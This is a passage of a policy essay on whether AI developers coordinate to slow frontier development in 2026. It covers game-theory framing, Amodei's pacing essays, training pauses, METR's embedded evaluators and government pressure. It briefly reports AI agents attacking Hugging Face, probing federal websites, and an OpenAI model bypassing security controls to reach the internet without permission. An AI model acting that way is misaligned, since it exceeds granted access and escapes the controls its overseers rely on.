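This counts against the proposal, but less than it seems to, because the three hadn't agreed that slowing down would make anyone safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a pause "made little sense" in 2023. He thinks the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and that studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the numerical game, if a lone racer added one percentage point to the risk instead of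 ten, C would have to be above 400, rather than 40, for restraint to be the best reply to restraint.

### Promises with conditions

Some companies also made promises. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy under which it would pause training if its safety measures didn't keep up with its models' capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu, pledged not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below thresholds they would set themselves.

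The promises became more conditional as competition continued. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Under the new policy, if Anthropic is ahead and the danger is serious, it will delay its work until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained or it is no longer ahead.

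These changes are to be expected under the first premise, since a developer in a coordination game shouldn't promise to stop regardless of what others do. But the proposal needs commitments that depend on whether rivals are willing to stop too, and Anthropic's depends on whether Anthropic is ahead. Two evenly matched developers could both adopt a policy like Anthropic's and keep racing each other.

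### Offers to stop if everyone stops

In January 2026, Amodei published a 38-page essay that warned of a "real danger" of civilisation-level damage from superhuman AI, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). A few days earlier, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he and Hassabis had said they would favour a pause, or at least a slower pace, if everyone else accepted it. Amodei added that he and Hassabis could probably work something out, but that China was the obstacle.

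These remarks are close to what von Wendt hoped for, with rivals telling each other in public that they would stop together. However, a developer in a prisoner's dilemma could sincerely say this too. It would welcome a pause enforced on both sides, but it would race if its rival stopped voluntarily. A developer's offer to stop if everyone stops therefore doesn't show what it would do if the others actually stopped.

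The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole frontier. They wrote that the world lacks these tools, and that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They didn't yet ask anybody to slow down. The number of signers has since grown from 1,171 to 1,386. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. John Schulman of Thinking Machines, who signed to help establish common knowledge, also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

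### Nine hours in September

On 12 September, Amodei went further and wrote that developers must improve AI more slowly. One reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

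By "pacing", Amodei means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. He doesn't mean that they stop training models, or that they advance at exactly the speed of safety research, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. He proposed three steps:

1. **Outside evaluators.** Each company would give independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for anyone else.
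2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Musk, who had stayed out of recent calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis said at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct, though the details needed work.

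This was probably the closest AI developers have come to the loudspeaker in the butcher and baker experiments. Four rivals had publicly endorsed the same message within nine hours, and each could see that the others had. But they had agreed only on a direction, and Berkowitz noted that it was not yet clear whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin, a former US Treasury official, thinks the companies see their situation as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. Strictly speaking, a developer that needs only assurance is in a coordination game. Martin also sees a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if the technology is possible, somebody will build it. Von Wendt feared this attitude would be self-fulfilling.

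David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic that night to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that their calls were an election stunt or a bid to shape regulation in their favour. Altman seemed to accept part of the challenge. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that he welcomed the idea of federal safety standards but said OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation, or for an exemption from competition law, before addressing safety.

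### Two delays

Two weeks later, OpenAI paused the training of its latest models. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company had disclosed hours earlier that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. The pause reportedly lasted 11 days. It was the second in three months, after one in July that followed the Hugging Face attack.

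On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced several voluntary steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined a possible law on frontier AI. The main step was to postpone pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then.

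Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will experiment with waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later ones more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Two weeks is short, but the rule covers internal use, which rivals can't easily see.

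The two companies had different reasons. A company whose agents have just misbehaved on government websites has legal and commercial reasons to stop, even if it has no competitors. Lotz adds that an OpenAI model had bypassed security controls to reach the internet without permission. OpenAI's pauses therefore show that incidents can lead a developer to hold back, as von Wendt expected, but they don't show that it held back because it trusted its rivals to do the same.

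Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, so it is better evidence that a developer will accept some disadvantage because of a general danger. He calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, six weeks would be about half of it.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), an online post about the announcement, one reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would use the time and computing power for the later stages of their training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that somebody would probably blow the whistle if such a publicly announced delay were a cover for racing.

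A third reader argued that Anthropic's position is rational if the company thinks things are more likely to go well when it moves quickly than when someone else does. This is Tan's "saviour premium" again, and it would explain why a company might accept a six-week delay but not one that made it lose the lead.

Anthropic announced the delay only after it had begun, so its rivals couldn't have responded earlier. On the day of the announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an OpenAI essay, *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans, but also that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They propose that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls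 this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

### Progress at twice the old rate

In early November, between the calls for a slowdown and the news of Anthropic's delay, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models faster. Anthropic had given METR unusual access to its internal data, and METR used the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's rough guess was that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

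The estimate could be too high. When METR included models from all developers, the increase was only 1.4 times. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) note that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, and that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress.

METR's study ended in late October, about six weeks after Amodei's September essay, and most of the progress it measured came before the essay. The study shows that Anthropic sped up during a year in which Amodei was already warning of disaster, but it provides little evidence about whether he has slowed the company down since.

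If the delay stopped all of Anthropic's progress for six weeks of the year, and the company improved its models at 1.9 times the old rate for the rest of it, it would still average about 1.7 times the old rate. Progress won't stop completely, because the company can keep improving the models it already has.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. This is a weakness of any promise in which a company both sets the limit and decides whether it has reached it.

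### Outsiders inside the companies

The closest any company came to matching another's restraint was in giving outside evaluators access. In *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, Nolan (2026) reports that Amodei promised them permanent access. Altman said within days that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies followed through. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), OpenAI announced agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

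Amodei describes how such practices can spread without enforcement, in what he calls a "race to the top". Many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This is one of the few concrete mechanisms anyone in the industry has offered for how restraint might spread, although the evidence for it is his own account. It probably works best for practices that a company can copy without falling behind, such as admitting evaluators.

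Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by staying at the frontier of AI development, Anthropic encourages its rivals not only to copy its safety practices but also to race towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if even the best safety practices are inadequate.

Evaluators could still help developers trust one another if they could show rivals that a company was keeping its word. Their first major report from inside Anthropic did little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This precaution was reasonable, but it left rivals with METR's conclusion that Anthropic was accelerating and little of the evidence behind it.

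That conclusion is about Anthropic's position in the race. It couldn't be about compliance, because the companies hadn't agreed on a speed limit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the report led many people to expect self-improving AI sooner, and in a close race such news can make rivals hurry. The same evaluators would be more useful for coordination if companies asked them to check something simple, such as whether Anthropic's pretraining really hadn't started.

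### Chinese developers

Berkowitz wrote in September that no similar change of mind was under way in China. The Chinese company Zhipu had signed the Seoul pledge, and in December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had signed voluntary commitments on safety testing and transparency. But these promises covered how companies should develop AI, not how fast. In November 2025, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, said publicly that he was pessimistic about AI's effect on society, though he was mainly worried about jobs.

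Chinese academics have followed the American debate. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai noted that Anthropic had attached strict limits to a proposal for leading laboratories to slow or pause training together. That doesn't show what Chinese developers would do if American developers stopped training.

Their silence isn't good evidence that they are committed to racing. A slowdown now would preserve the American lead, so a company that was behind would have reason to stay quiet even if it feared the danger. Amodei's plan also offers China less than equal terms, since it combines cooperation with continued export controls on AI chips. In laboratory experiments, unequal groups usually succeeded only if the richer players gave up more than the poorer ones.

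The effect on American developers is the same whether the Chinese companies are committed to racing or only cautious. Amodei wrote in September that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, which he puts at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. That limit would allow a six-week delay but not a pause of several years.

### Governments in the background

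The leaders who gave the clearest warnings didn't claim that companies could coordinate on their own. Amodei wants enforcement through a law requiring risk assessments, outside testing and limits on self-improving AI. Under his proposal, according to Ortutay, a company couldn't train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds unless their safety and security had improved too.

Competitors that agree to hold back a product may break competition law, and Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. His request for that support is compatible with unenforced restraint, because a government could permit an agreement without enforcing it. The lack of an explicit agreement among American developers may therefore partly reflect the law rather than distrust.

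The US government had begun intervening before the September essay. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company couldn't restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of one of its models at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes how these interventions came to resemble a licensing system, although the administration had called its framework voluntary.

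On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary and have no legal force, but the companies made them to an administration that had recently taken two of Anthropic's models off the market.

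This makes it hard to say why companies held back. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it didn't choose. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders was already pushing to force a pause, and legislators were asking to stay in session to deal with the threat. Molecular biologists were also expecting official rules when they paused some of their experiments in 1974. Even the agreement on evaluators isn't a clear example of voluntary coordination, though Altman promised to follow Anthropic two weeks before the Accord.

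But the government gave companies mixed signals about slowing down. Condon reports that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers, and that Trump then told reporters the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China. A company that wanted to go slower therefore had reason to fear both new rules and official displeasure. The record can't show what developers would do without a government, because they haven't been in that situation.

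### Two readings of the record

On a hopeful reading, public understanding of the danger has changed what companies do. No leading developer joined the pause that the 2023 letter asked for, but in 2026 OpenAI halted training twice and postponed its stock market listing. Altman gave unfinished safety work as the reason for postponing the listing. Anthropic delayed a major model even though no incident had forced it to. These changes came after vivid accidents and a very public agreement among rivals, roughly as von Wendt had hoped.

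Investors' reaction gives this reading a little more support. Some replies to Grace's essay had blamed investor pressure for the race, and AI stocks did fall after the September calls for a slowdown, as Martin points out. But Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. One day's trading in a new and volatile stock is weak evidence, but it suggests that a chief executive can delay briefly without losing investors' support.

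Sceptics answer that the statements required little of developers, who kept racing. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* makes this case about his earlier warnings. It points out that Amodei worried about takeovers by undemocratic countries with large data centres, yet let such countries invest in Anthropic. He also called for strong governance of AI companies while reportedly planning a stock market listing that would weaken Anthropic's governance. Anthropic has since gone public and raised $81 billion. Its models were improving about twice as fast as before, and it still describes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

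The two readings are partly compatible. The delays were real changes in conduct, so not everything since September has been talk. But they were short, each company chose its own terms, and neither made its delay depend on what the other did. The third premise requires developers to hold back because they expect others to. The only clear case of one developer following another was in admitting evaluators, which doesn't slow developers much.

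Anthropic's decision in January could be more informative. If it extends the delay while its rivals are training new models, it will be giving up more than it has so far. If a rival then slows down too, that would be the first real sign of one company holding back in response to another. But the government's minimum standards are due the same month, so it may still be hard to tell whether the companies were responding to each other or to the government.
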